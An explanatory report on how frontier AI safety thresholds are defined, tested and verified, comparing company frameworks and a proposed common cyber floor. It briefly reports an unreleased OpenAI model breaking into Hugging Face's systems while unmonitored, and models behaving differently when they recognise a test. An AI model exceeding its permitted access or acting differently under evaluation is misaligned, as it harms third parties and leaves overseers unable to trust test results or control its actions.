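# Can safety thresholds for frontier AI be given credible public guidance without shared testing?

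## What are safety thresholds, and what makes guidance about them credible?

A safety threshold for AI is a limit that a company or government sets in advance. A model that crosses it needs stronger safeguards before further development or release. Most such thresholds concern frontier models, the general-purpose models at or near the most capable at the time. The frontier moves as models improve, so *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) defines it by capability rather than by a fixed size or amount of training computation.

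A developer is the company that trains a frontier model and decides on its release. Testers run evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or how it behaves, to find out which side of a threshold the model falls on. Many developers publish a safety framework, a document that sets out their thresholds and what they will do when a model reaches them. Twelve companies published or updated one in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

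### Three kinds of threshold

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, sort thresholds by the quantity they limit.

A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which legal duties apply. The European Union's AI Act sets one at 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. Developers can count these operations and forecast the total before training starts.

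A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. OpenAI's framework, as METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) reproduces it, has one for biology and chemistry: the model gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats. "Counterfactual" here means help beyond what the novice could have got from the tools of 2021. (METR is a non-profit that evaluates AI models.)

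A risk threshold is a level of expected harm that somebody has decided is unacceptable. The clearest examples come from older industries such as US aviation, where the probability of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. For AI, Koessler and colleagues suggest a template in which the likelihood of cybercriminals using a system to cause X amount of damage must not rise by more than Y percentage points. They don't specify X or Y.

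They also give each kind of threshold a different use. Training computation is a poor guide to danger, so a compute threshold works as a first filter for models that deserve a closer look. Capability thresholds trigger the safeguards. Risk thresholds would be the ideal basis for the decision if anyone could estimate the risk reliably.

### Why capability stands in for risk

People in this debate ultimately care about risk, but companies test for capabilities, which can be a poor guide to it. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop of 22 experts, describes capabilities as sources of risk and not as risks in themselves. Harm also depends on who wants to cause it and how well the targets defend themselves.

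*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for the harm an AI model adds. For each type of attack, it multiplies three numbers: attempts per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the harm from each success. The calculation is done with and without the AI model, and the difference is the harm the model adds. This result is then scaled by the release condition, which is how the developer makes the model available. The scaling factor is 1 for access through a public online service and less than 1 for restricted access. It can be more than 1 for freely downloadable weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), because users can copy the model and remove its safeguards.

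In a hypothetical case, people make 10,000 attempts a year, one in a hundred succeeds, and each success costs the victim $1 million. The total harm is $100 million a year. A model that doubles the success rate adds another $100 million if it is open to anyone online and used in every attempt, but only $10 million if restricted access limits its use to a tenth of attempts. The model's capabilities are the same in both cases. An evaluation of those capabilities can help estimate the success rate, but it provides very little information about how many people will try.

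Those missing numbers are hard to obtain. Koessler and colleagues point out that there are few past incidents to learn from, and that the worst outcomes are rare events that no one may have thought of. The relevant knowledge is also split between companies, which know what their models can do and how customers use them, and governments, which hold the intelligence on malicious actors and society's weak points. Finally, a company that may release its model only if the estimated risk is low has an incentive to produce a low estimate, and the method leaves it plenty of room to do so.

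They therefore recommended a compromise. Companies should decide how much risk is too much, work out roughly which capabilities would push risk past that level, and then base most decisions on capability tests. Risk estimates should inform those decisions but not determine them.

Practice has changed little since 2024. METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve frameworks it compared in December 2025. Bengio and Clare's team report that frameworks, unlike risk management in aviation or nuclear power, typically have no explicit quantitative risk thresholds. In September 2026, Jackson and colleagues still saw no consensus on the state of the art in AI risk modelling. Even the industry's own body, the Frontier Model Forum, lists how to determine that a model has crossed a threshold as an open question in *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*.

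### What companies promised at Seoul

Today's safety thresholds owe much to the AI summit held in Seoul in 2024. On 21 May that year, the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and China's Zhipu, had agreed to the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company promised to set out the thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". It would also explain how it had chosen them, give specific examples of intolerable situations, and check how close its models were to reaching them. If no safeguard could keep risk below a threshold, the company would not develop or deploy the model. The companies were to publish their frameworks before the next summit, in France in early 2025.

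Four more companies signed later, bringing the total to twenty. By December 2025, twelve of them had published a framework. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index of these documents, lists six signatories that have published nothing, including Mistral AI and Zhipu.

The commitments are voluntary and give little detail about who checks compliance. The closing definitions include the sentence "It should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached," but the operative clause gives that job to the companies themselves. The companies also promised the public transparency, except where it would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the benefit to society. More detailed information goes to "trusted actors", including the government of the country where the company has its headquarters, so citizens of other countries have a much weaker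 claim to it.

The next day, ministers from 27 countries and the EU issued the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). They planned to identify thresholds for severe risk together with companies and researchers, with proposals due before the French summit. They also planned to share evaluation datasets "as appropriate" and to collaborate on guidelines for safety testing. So the idea that common thresholds need some common testing was there from the start.

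### What guidance can tell the public

Guidance about thresholds may tell people where a threshold lies, whether a given model has crossed it, or what they should then do. Each of these needs different evidence.

Setting a safety threshold requires a decision about how much harm is tolerable. That decision can be made without testing, and testing could not show whether it is right. Societies make it very differently. In a survey that Koessler and colleagues cite, the acceptable yearly likelihood of an accident killing 1,000 people was one in a million for the transport of dangerous substances in Britain and one in a hundred billion for fixed installations and tunnels in Switzerland.

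Whether a model has crossed a safety threshold is a factual question about a specific version of that model, and the answer can be "we cannot rule it out" as well as "yes" or "no". In 2025 several developers announced that they could not rule out that further testing would show a crossing, and they applied stronger safeguards as a precaution. Such an announcement is good guidance as long as nobody reports it as a "yes" or "no".

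Advice on what to do depends on factors outside the model, such as the conditions of its release and how exposed the recipient is. A model that is good at hacking is a greater threat to a hospital running old software than to a bakery. Safety frameworks offer little help with such advice. METR identifies nine common elements in them, such as securing model weights and halting deployment, and all nine concern what the developer will do.

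### Four conditions of credibility

People outside the developer have good reason to believe guidance about a threshold when four things hold:

- Precision: the threshold is specific enough for two readers to agree on what would count as crossing it.
- Measurement: someone has tested the model against it.
- Independent repetition: a party with no stake in the answer can repeat the test.
- Stated limits: the guidance gives the uncertainty of the result and the consequences that follow from it.

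Thresholds are hard to state precisely. Jackson and colleagues say that "meaningful uplift", a common phrase in thresholds for biological weapons, describes the right concern but lacks the numbers needed for consistent enforcement. Numbers can also mislead if their scope is vague. US regulators used to limit the risk from a rocket launch to 30 in a million for each of three hazards: debris, toxic release and blast. They later replaced these limits with a single one of 100 in a million for all three hazards combined. The new limit is about as strict as the old ones, though it looks three times as lax.

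The baseline causes similar problems for AI. A threshold that limits added risk needs a baseline to measure it against, and Koessler and colleagues note that nobody has settled whether that baseline includes AI systems already on the market. If it also included systems that competitors are expected to release, each company could use its competitors' recklessness to justify its own.

An evaluation score means little unless readers know how the test was run. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) recommends that every evaluation report record the version of the system, its environment, the task, the criteria for success and the assumptions that link the observed behaviour to risk. It also recommends recording the elicitation procedure, which is what the testers did to bring out the model's full ability, because testers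 who make little effort will underestimate that ability.

The argument for having others repeat a developer's safety tests is that the developer has a stake in the result. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, argue that standards of evidence in AI safety are backwards, since the claims with the largest consequences are often the hardest to reproduce. For example, to check a claim that outside testers found a model's help with weapons did not exceed the threshold, a reader needs the test protocol, the threshold and the reasons for it, and the scope of the questions. Developers almost never publish the protocol or the reasons for the threshold.

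Publishing a test for bioweapons skills could itself be dangerous, so Vishwarupe and colleagues propose that approved reviewers examine such material in confidence. If even that is impossible, they would let a developer describe what it did but not use the result to support a claim that the model is below a threshold. This seems right, because a test can be repeated without being public, as long as somebody independent can run it.

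Tests can show that a model has a dangerous capability more reliably than they can show that it lacks one. If a model breaks into a well-defended network during a test, it has the ability to do so, but a failure may mean only that the testers used the wrong tools or stopped too early. Some models also recognise that they are in a test and behave differently. The Singapore Consensus states that the worst behaviour testers find is only a lower bound on what a model might do, and that current tests cannot rule out a given harmful capability. A finding that a model has crossed a threshold can therefore be firm, while a finding that it has not always needs a qualification about how thoroughly it was tested. The same statement should give the consequences, because a label such as "High" does not explain them.

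Guidance can meet all four conditions and still be of little use. For example, a compute threshold is about as precise as a threshold can be, and a government could in principle audit the count. But the public would learn only how much computation was used to train the model, which isn't enough to judge whether the model is safe.

### What shared testing consists of

Shared testing infrastructure means common tasks and test setups, plus the model access, staff and reporting rules that let several parties run them and compare the results. Each part supports particular conditions.

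| Part | What it contributes | Conditions it serves |
|---|---|---|
| Common tasks | Turn the words of a threshold into things a model does or fails to do | Precision |
| Common test setups | Fix the tools, prompts, software and limits, so that a second tester runs the same test | Independent repetition |
| Model access | Lets people outside the developer test the right version, with safeguards off where necessary | Measurement, independent repetition |
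| Staff | Bring out the model's full ability and judge the results | Measurement, independent repetition |
| Reporting rules | Oblige testers to record the setup, their effort and their assumptions, and to say what follows from the result | Independent repetition, stated limits |

Developers and evaluators have conflicting interests over access. A developer wants to protect its weights, and an evaluator does not want the developer to see the tests beforehand. Ideally, according to the Singapore Consensus, the evaluator would never get direct access to the weights and the developer would never learn exactly which tests were run. Methods for building such secure systems exist, but developers and auditors are well behind in putting them into practice. Staff are also scarce. Qiao and colleagues assessed 24 countries using public information up to August 2026 and found that most were weaker in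 technical evaluation and verification than in setting up institutions.

Anterola and colleagues want a common floor and a common procedure for measuring models against it. The floor is a minimum threshold that binds every developer, though any of them may set a stricter one. A common procedure alone would let outsiders rank models on the same scale, but each company would still choose its own limit. If companies shared only the floor, they could all agree to the same wording and each test for it in their own way.

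None of the four conditions strictly requires shared testing. One independent body with good access and its own private tests could meet all four for a single model, as long as another disinterested party could rerun those tests. Problems arise when a second body tests the same model differently and gets a different result, or when the public wants to compare that model with a rival.

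## Can outsiders tell when a company's threshold has been crossed?

On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced that its model Astra had become the first to cross the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives the wording of the threshold and describes the main tests, so Astra is a good case for seeing how much an outsider can check.

### OpenAI's cyber threshold and Astra

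A model is Critical if it can, without human help, find and exploit unknown flaws (zero-days) "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems". It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a high-level goal.

OpenAI first ran Astra on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks, and it scored 100%. Some of that material might have been in Astra's training data, so OpenAI built a private version from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra again did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, and found and used two zero-days. Experts then had it attack a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It broke out of the browser to run commands on the underlying computer, and it went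 from an ordinary user account to full control of the operating system.

These results are strong evidence that Astra is very good at hacking, but weaker evidence that it meets the threshold as written. One browser and one operating system are not obviously "many" systems, and the announcement doesn't define "many", "hardened" or "critical". OpenAI reached its conclusion by considering the results together. Another team with the same results could reasonably have waited until Astra had broken into more systems before concluding that it met the threshold.

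There are still good reasons to believe the finding. It was inconvenient for OpenAI, which had delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened its safeguards. Outsiders can also check part of it, because OpenAI is reporting the two zero-days to the software's maintainers, who can see whether the flaws are real. A finding that a model is below a threshold gives outsiders no similar evidence to check.

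A developer can get this wrong, as OpenAI did that same summer. During testing, one of its unreleased models (not Astra) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's chief scientist said the company was not monitoring the model because it had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). OpenAI made this mistake despite having full access to the model, and nobody outside the company was in a position to correct it.

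Outsiders also had little time to react to the Astra finding. According to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI had decided by 7 August that the model might have Critical capabilities. It confirmed this publicly on 1 September and released the model two days later, restating the finding in its *Safety overview* (2026). Even a body that already has access cannot repeat a serious cyber evaluation in two days.

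The problem is more basic with Anthropic, because its current policy has no cyber threshold. Version 2.2, from May 2025, covered cyber operations, although Anthropic had not decided what level of ability should trigger stronger safeguards. Anthropic dropped the category when it rewrote the policy in February 2026, and gave no reason in the policy's changelog. It can still test its models for hacking ability and publish the results, but readers have no company threshold to compare them with.

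### Three wordings for biological weapons

All three companies have thresholds for biological weapons, and the table compares the ones that concern non-experts. Anthropic's wording comes from version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July. The wording for the other two comes from METR's December 2025 comparison, which used version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework.

| Company | Who gets help | What the help must lead to | Compared with |
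|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI ("High") | Anyone with a basic relevant technical background | Creating a known biological or chemical threat | Tools available in 2021 |
| Anthropic ("non-novel" weapons) | People with, for example, an undergraduate science degree | Obtaining and deploying a weapon that could cause catastrophic damage | Not stated |
| Google DeepMind ("uplift level 1") | Actors with low to medium resources | Additional expected harm "at severe scale" | A world without generative AI |

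These differences can change whether the same model counts as crossing a threshold. Suppose a developer switches off a model's safeguards and runs a trial in which volunteers with basic biology training try to make a stand-in for a known toxin. One in a hundred succeeds with the tools available in 2021, and 41 in a hundred succeed with the model. The model meets OpenAI's wording because it gives novices a large amount of help in creating a known threat.

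To apply Google DeepMind's wording, somebody also has to estimate the harm. Suppose there are ten real attempts a year, and a successful attack kills five people on average because the toxin is hard to spread. The model raises the success rate by 40 percentage points, which means 10 × 0.4 × 5 = 20 extra deaths a year. That's probably not what Google DeepMind means by "severe scale", though its threshold doesn't give a number. OpenAI would therefore announce a crossing and Google DeepMind would not, even though both had applied their own wording correctly.

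A more pessimistic assessor might conclude from the same trial that the model's help would carry over to contagious diseases. If each of the ten attempts has a one in a thousand chance of starting an outbreak that kills a million people, the expected toll is 10,000 deaths a year. On that estimate, the model also meets Google DeepMind's wording. The model and the trial are the same in both assessments, and only the guesses about attackers and diseases differ.

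The trial would not settle Anthropic's threshold either, since it ended when the volunteers had made the toxin and Anthropic's wording also covers deployment.

OpenAI's threshold is also meant to track severe harm, since its framework defines High capabilities as those that significantly increase existing routes to such harm. But OpenAI made that judgement when it wrote the threshold, so its testers don't have to make it again for every model. This makes OpenAI's wording easier to test, while Google DeepMind's is closer to what people worry about. Until companies share a minimum standard, outsiders can learn little about which of two models is more dangerous from the news that one has crossed its company's biological threshold and the other has not.

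Wording can also become more precise over time. Anthropic's 2025 threshold for advanced weapons referred to substantially helping "moderately resourced state programs". In May 2026 the company revised its threshold for novel weapons, and the current version describes a team with millions of dollars that could use the model in place of a world-leading specialist. Footnotes put the number of such specialists at perhaps hundreds, set the best AI models of 2023 as the point of comparison, and specify weapons that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19. With these details, two readers would be judging the same question, though they could still disagree about whether a model can replace a specialist.

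### Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research

All three companies also track AI that automates AI research. Anthropic's reason is that this could speed up AI progress so much that every other threat arrives sooner.

Anthropic will treat its threshold as crossed if either of two conditions is met. The first is that its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The second is that AI progress has doubled in speed, or Anthropic expects it to, and automated research is plausibly a large part of the cause. Doubling means two years of progress in one, so if a normal year multiplies the effective scale of AI training by nine (three times the computation, used three times as efficiently), a year at double speed multiplies it by 81 (9 × 9).

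Anthropic concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". The February version described compressing two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. As Anthropic (2026) acknowledges on its page of policy updates, readers pointed out that this might refer either to AI capabilities or to researchers' productivity, and in April the company specified capabilities. In July it clarified that the threshold would not be crossed if AI tools doubled the pace of research while a chip shortage halved it, because overall progress would continue on trend and not accelerate.

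These revisions make the threshold clearer, and Anthropic published each one with an explanation, but an outsider still couldn't apply the threshold. Outsiders can see how quickly released models improve, but only the company knows what its unreleased models can do and how much of its research they are doing. Even someone with that information would have to estimate how fast progress would have been without AI.

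Another concern is that Anthropic dropped a threshold just as it was finding it hard to show that its models were below it. On 10 February 2026, it announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an older, lower threshold, which concerned automating the work of entry-level researchers. It added that ruling this out was getting harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Two weeks later it replaced the whole policy, and the current version has no threshold at that level. The public did get something in return, because Anthropic had already promised to publish a report on the risk of sabotage for every future model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5.

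### From thresholds to arguments

The largest change of 2026 was in what companies promise to do when a model crosses a threshold. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of causing a catastrophe unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0 replaced this commitment with two lists: what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its rivals do, and what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic will not commit to following the industry list unilaterally. It argues that if one careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful developers will set the pace, and the world may end up less safe.

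Version 3.0 also changed the standard of proof. Anthropic wrote that it could not say in detail which evaluations would show that a model had passed a threshold, or which safeguards would then be enough. It now wants developers to make "a strong argument" that the risk is low.

OpenAI has moved in a similar direction. In August it announced that it would change its Preparedness Framework, citing the Hugging Face incident and Astra's cyber abilities. Most of that document dates from December 2023, Constantin reports, and OpenAI no longer thought it fitted the systems it was building. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by reward). OpenAI's "aspirational north star" is a safety case, a structured argument with evidence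 that a system's risk is acceptable, but it doubted that AI safety cases could soon be as rigorous as those in older industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It also said it was working on a framework to codify these practices. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out safeguards for each stage of a model's life: isolated environments during research, alignment tests and close monitoring while staff use the model, and protection against misuse and misalignment after release.

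Google DeepMind kept its thresholds and added earlier ones in version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), dated 17 April. These "tracked capability levels" lead to assessment and safeguards once a risk becomes significant but before it is critical. This early warning is useful to outsiders only if somebody publishes it. The company also raised its security standard for misuse risks to cover insiders and well-resourced criminal or terrorist groups, according to the newsletter post *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*.

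A good safety case would give the public more information than a label such as "High" because it would include the assumptions that connect a test result to a risk. But it is harder to check. A reader can compare a score with a limit in a minute, but judging a long technical argument takes expertise and access to the evidence. If the company publishes only the safety case's conclusion, the public is worse off than with a simple threshold.

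### Who decides, and what they publish

At all three companies, staff run or commission the tests and the company decides what the results mean.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of the company's own leaders, recommends safeguards. According to OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, senior management can accept or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. The company publishes its findings with each frontier release.

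Anthropic's internal experts draft a Risk Report every three to six months, which covers whether the company believes it has crossed its thresholds. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision, then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate governance body. If the case for going ahead depends heavily on rivals' models being just as risky, the board and the trust must approve the report. Anthropic may leave sensitive material out of the public version, but it must disclose that it has done so, and at least 200 employees see the full text.

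Google DeepMind, too, makes its own "explicit determinations of risk acceptability" (Google DeepMind, 2025) at the end of its assessments. It brings in external parties "where required or appropriate", according to its *Frontier safety*.

Anthropic's rules on external review are partly circular. The company must get a full outside review when a Risk Report is heavily redacted and covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research. But Anthropic itself decides whether a model has crossed it. If it wrongly concludes that a model is below the threshold, it doesn't have to bring in the reviewer who might notice the mistake. Since April 2026, the trust has been able to ask for a review at any time. This is a real safeguard, but it depends on the trust suspecting a problem.

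*Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the research institute GovAI, welcomes the Risk Reports as a gain in transparency but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting. Outsiders also depended on self-reporting in October 2024, when Anthropic disclosed that some of its evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or make several attempts. Anthropic deserves credit for admitting this, but the public learned that the tests might have underestimated the models only because the company chose to mention it.

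Outside involvement is growing. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes alignment evaluations by the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, and by the safety lab Apollo Research. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes how, in November, the company began letting Apollo, METR and two other organisations work inside it, under rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. They assess alignment, safeguards and monitoring, which are important but separate from whether a model's abilities have crossed a threshold.

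### How the frameworks compare with one another

All twelve frameworks in METR's comparison include safeguards on deployment, some form of accountability and a plan for updates, and eleven cover the security of model weights. Nine have conditions for halting deployment and eight for halting development. Only seven commit the company to bringing out a model's full ability during tests, which is the least common promise and the one that matters most for believing a result below a threshold. METR counted whether each element was present, so vague and firm promises score the same. The count also predates the 2026 revisions.

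Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the same twelve companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, so companies could raise their scores substantially without new science.

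No company scored as high as 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Most used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development, and left it unclear who had the final say. Stelling and colleagues conclude that the frameworks work better as internal tools than as a way for outsiders to hold companies to account. This fits the frameworks' original purpose. An author who helped METR develop the idea in 2023 writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that it was meant partly to force developers to work urgently on reducing risks.

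The grades warrant some caution because they rest on subjective judgement and measure what companies wrote, which may differ from what they do. The ideal that the companies fell short of comes from an earlier proposal by Campos and others, and Campos is one of the graders. Readers who think aviation is a poor model for AI will give the absolute scores less weight. The finding about discretionary language is more reliable, since anyone can search the frameworks for the phrases.

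Experts outside the companies seem to want stricter oversight of thresholds. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) invited 379 experts to give their views on 98 statements in September and October 2024, and 166 (43.8%) took part. Participants generally agreed that neither companies nor governments should set thresholds alone, that outsiders should be able to verify them, and that governments should be able to enforce them. Most also wanted companies to disclose publicly when a model exceeds a threshold.

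They broadly favoured using several types of threshold, each for its own purpose. They disagreed about the role of compute thresholds, but widely agreed that training compute alone should not determine whether a model's risk is unacceptable. They also disagreed about how to justify particular thresholds and how many levels there should be. Some doubted that thresholds were a suitable tool at all.

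The survey did not sample experts at random. About 71% of the invitations went to a network that advises the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, and the rest went to AI researchers elsewhere. Around 160 people answered the opening questions, and around 113 answered the last ones. Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that a questionnaire all about thresholds may have suggested that thresholds are desirable. The survey is decent evidence that policy experts in 2024 did not want companies to set their own limits unsupervised, but it can't show which limits would be right.

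### The case for flexible wording

Developers have a serious argument for keeping their wording loose. When Anthropic stopped naming its tests in advance in October 2024, it explained that fixed tests might miss new dangers or set off alarms too early, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. Microsoft similarly defends qualitative thresholds in its framework on the grounds that the understanding of AI risk is still developing.

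The Astra case supports giving companies some flexibility in how they judge thresholds. If OpenAI had defined Critical as a certain score on ExploitBench, Astra's perfect result would have put it over the threshold, even though the model might have seen the answers in training. OpenAI needed the freedom to build a new test and bring in experts. GovAI adds that it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain promises it won't follow, but worries that other companies will use Anthropic's rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

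So flexibility helps with measurement, the second of the four conditions of credibility. It does more harm to precision, but a company can repair much of that by publishing, for each model, exactly what it meant by words such as "many" and "severe" and what result would have changed its conclusion. Flexible wording is also compatible with stated limits, such as Anthropic's remark about subjective assessments.

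The need to update tests is a reason to choose them late, but not a reason for the developer alone to run them or judge the results. Anthropic more or less accepts this. It warns that one developer's idea of good risk assessment "may be very different from another's", and it thinks third parties should ultimately decide which safety arguments are adequate. It calls its current use of external reviewers an experiment because there are no well-established organisations or procedures for the job.

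## How can a threshold be turned into a test?

To test a model against a threshold, someone must first replace words such as "severe" and "meaningful" with something a tester can count. Anterola and colleagues attempted this in July 2026 for cyberattacks, biological weapons and automated AI research. They produced a cyber test that an institute could run today and a formula for the pace of AI research, but they could not justify a number for biological weapons.

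### Putting a price on cyberattacks

For misuse, Anterola and colleagues start from their formula for the harm that each type of attack causes:

expected harm per year = N (attempts) × P (chance of success) × h (harm per success)

The calculation adds up the difference that AI makes across all types of attack, then multiplies the total by s, a number that represents the release condition. For public online access, s is 1.

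Their cyber figures build on an estimate by Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year. They divide this sum among ten types of attack. One type is ransomware and network takeovers at large companies. They assign it 50,000 attempts a year, a 50% success rate and a cost of $4 million per success, which comes to $100 billion a year (50,000 × 0.5 × $4 million).

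They next suppose that anyone online can use a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. Attempts of this type rise by 10%, and the extra ones succeed 60% of the time, which adds 5,000 × 0.6 × $4 million = $12 billion a year. Phishing and account theft add $19.2 billion, mostly because there are 16 million more attempts. The total for all ten types is $67.9 billion.

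The limit here is $1 billion, the level of damage at which laws in California and New York treat a risk as catastrophic. Staying below it requires s to be at most 1 ÷ 67.9, or about 0.0147, so the developer would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of what public access allows.

Exposure depends on what share of attackers get access, how much of the model's ability they can use, how fast they can work and how often they escape detection. Leaks, such as stolen weights, add to this. If a tenth of attackers get access and the safeguards halve each of the other three factors, exposure before leaks is 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 1.25%, which leaves about 0.2 percentage points for leaks.

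| Release condition | Multiplier (s) | Added harm per year |
|---|---|---|
| Freely downloadable weights | 2 | $135.8 billion |
| Public online service | 1 | $67.9 billion |
| Public service with safety filters | 0.45 to 0.60 | $39.3 billion |
| Vetted users only | 0.001 to 0.09 | $0.32 billion |
| Internal use | About 0 | Under $0.01 billion |

Some multipliers vary with the attacker. Vetting keeps out nearly all low-skilled criminals, but a hostile state can pose as a legitimate customer.

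### Which of the numbers are guesses?

Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that nearly all of their numbers are assumptions. The $500 billion total has an outside source, but its 90% confidence interval runs from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They chose the attempts, success rates and costs for the ten types of attack to add up to that total. The number of extra attempts and the release multipliers are their own guesses.

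The 60% success rate comes from a test in which Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack in 6 of 10 attempts. The paper also estimates the same rate by multiplying the chances of getting through each phase of an attack, which gives 8.4%, about seven times lower. Anterola and colleagues do not resolve this discrepancy. Using the lower rate would reduce the total from $67.9 billion to about $52 billion.

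The calculation also overstates the harm by giving defenders no benefit from AI, and understates it by assuming that the model helps only the extra attackers. If 60% of all 55,000 attempts against large companies succeeded, they would cause $132 billion in harm, and the model would have added $32 billion instead of $12 billion.

The $1 billion figure in California's law isn't quite comparable either, because it refers to damage from a single incident, while the $67.9 billion is a yearly total made up mostly of small crimes.

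A bigger problem is that the model's measured hacking ability has little effect on the result. About 73% of the added harm comes from phishing, scams and common malware, and the calculation assigns this harm to the model whatever it scores on the simulated attack. In the calculation, a model that completes the simulation in 6 of 10 attempts adds $67.9 billion in harm, and one that completes it in 2 of 10 adds $55.9 billion. A model that never completes it still adds about $50 billion, which puts it at fifty times the limit as soon as the public can use it.

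Anterola and colleagues claim only one firm result, that public access to a model like Mythos Preview would add more than $1 billion a year in harm even if cybercrime costs only $100 billion. In that case, the added harm is $13.6 billion. The result still holds when they account for AI helping defenders. But they don't vary their guesses about the number of extra attempts. If those guesses were all 20 times too high, the added harm would be less than $0.7 billion.

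So the 1.5% figure is a poor basis for telling the public that a release is safe or unsafe. The calculation is more useful for identifying what to measure. A company that restricts a model to vetted users can report how many impostors pass its identity checks and how often users get around its monitoring, and an auditor can verify both figures.

### The proposed cyber floor

Anterola and colleagues propose a common floor because a company with a weak or vague threshold puts pressure on its rivals to match it. A common floor reduces that pressure because outsiders can see which companies have reached it. This argument doesn't depend on the dollar figures.

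The lowest cyber floor is a full completion of "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a company network built by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). The attack involves 32 steps and about 20 computers, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. The model starts with a foothold in the network and has to take over the whole network. If it succeeds within 100 million tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes), its developer must apply stronger safeguards. Reaching the floor does not determine whether the developer may release the model.

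They chose this test because models had not yet reached its maximum score, AISI had run it on several generations of models, and it covers a whole attack. They rejected another well-known set of hacking tasks because models already solved about 93% of them. They also rejected OpenAI's in-house version of a third test because outsiders could not compare its results with anyone else's.

The test requires one full completion rather than, say, a 5% success rate for two reasons. No model had completed the range before 2026, so the first completion marked a real change in ability. A line between "never" and "sometimes" is also harder to dispute than a chosen percentage, which somebody would have to defend.

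OpenAI classified GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, as High for cybersecurity and added safeguards. Anthropic's Mythos Preview, released the same month, did better than GPT-5.5 on the same cyber range, but Anthropic had no cyber threshold for it to cross. The proposed common floor would have required both companies to strengthen their safeguards.

The token budget is part of the threshold because models get further when they can work for longer. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off, so a model that never finishes at 100 million tokens might finish at a billion. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the cost of a 100-million-token run at about $85 for two Claude models. A billion tokens would therefore cost about $850, which attackers can afford. The fixed budget makes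 results comparable, but those results are limited evidence of what a patient attacker could do.

Anterola and colleagues also sketch higher floors for models that find new flaws on their own and for models that break into well-defended networks. They think the lowest floor can be verified now but not enforced, because no authority can yet demand the necessary audits or punish a company that ignores the result.

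### Results by model

The table combines figures from Anterola and colleagues with AISI's own reports, including *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The results for Kimi K3, a Chinese model from Moonshot AI, come from *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). CAISI is the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

| Model | Released | Attempts at 100 million tokens | Average steps (of 32) | Full completions |
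|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | None (10 at 10 million) | 1.7 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 | 11 | 0 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | February 2026 | 5 | About 11 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 10 | 16 | 0 |
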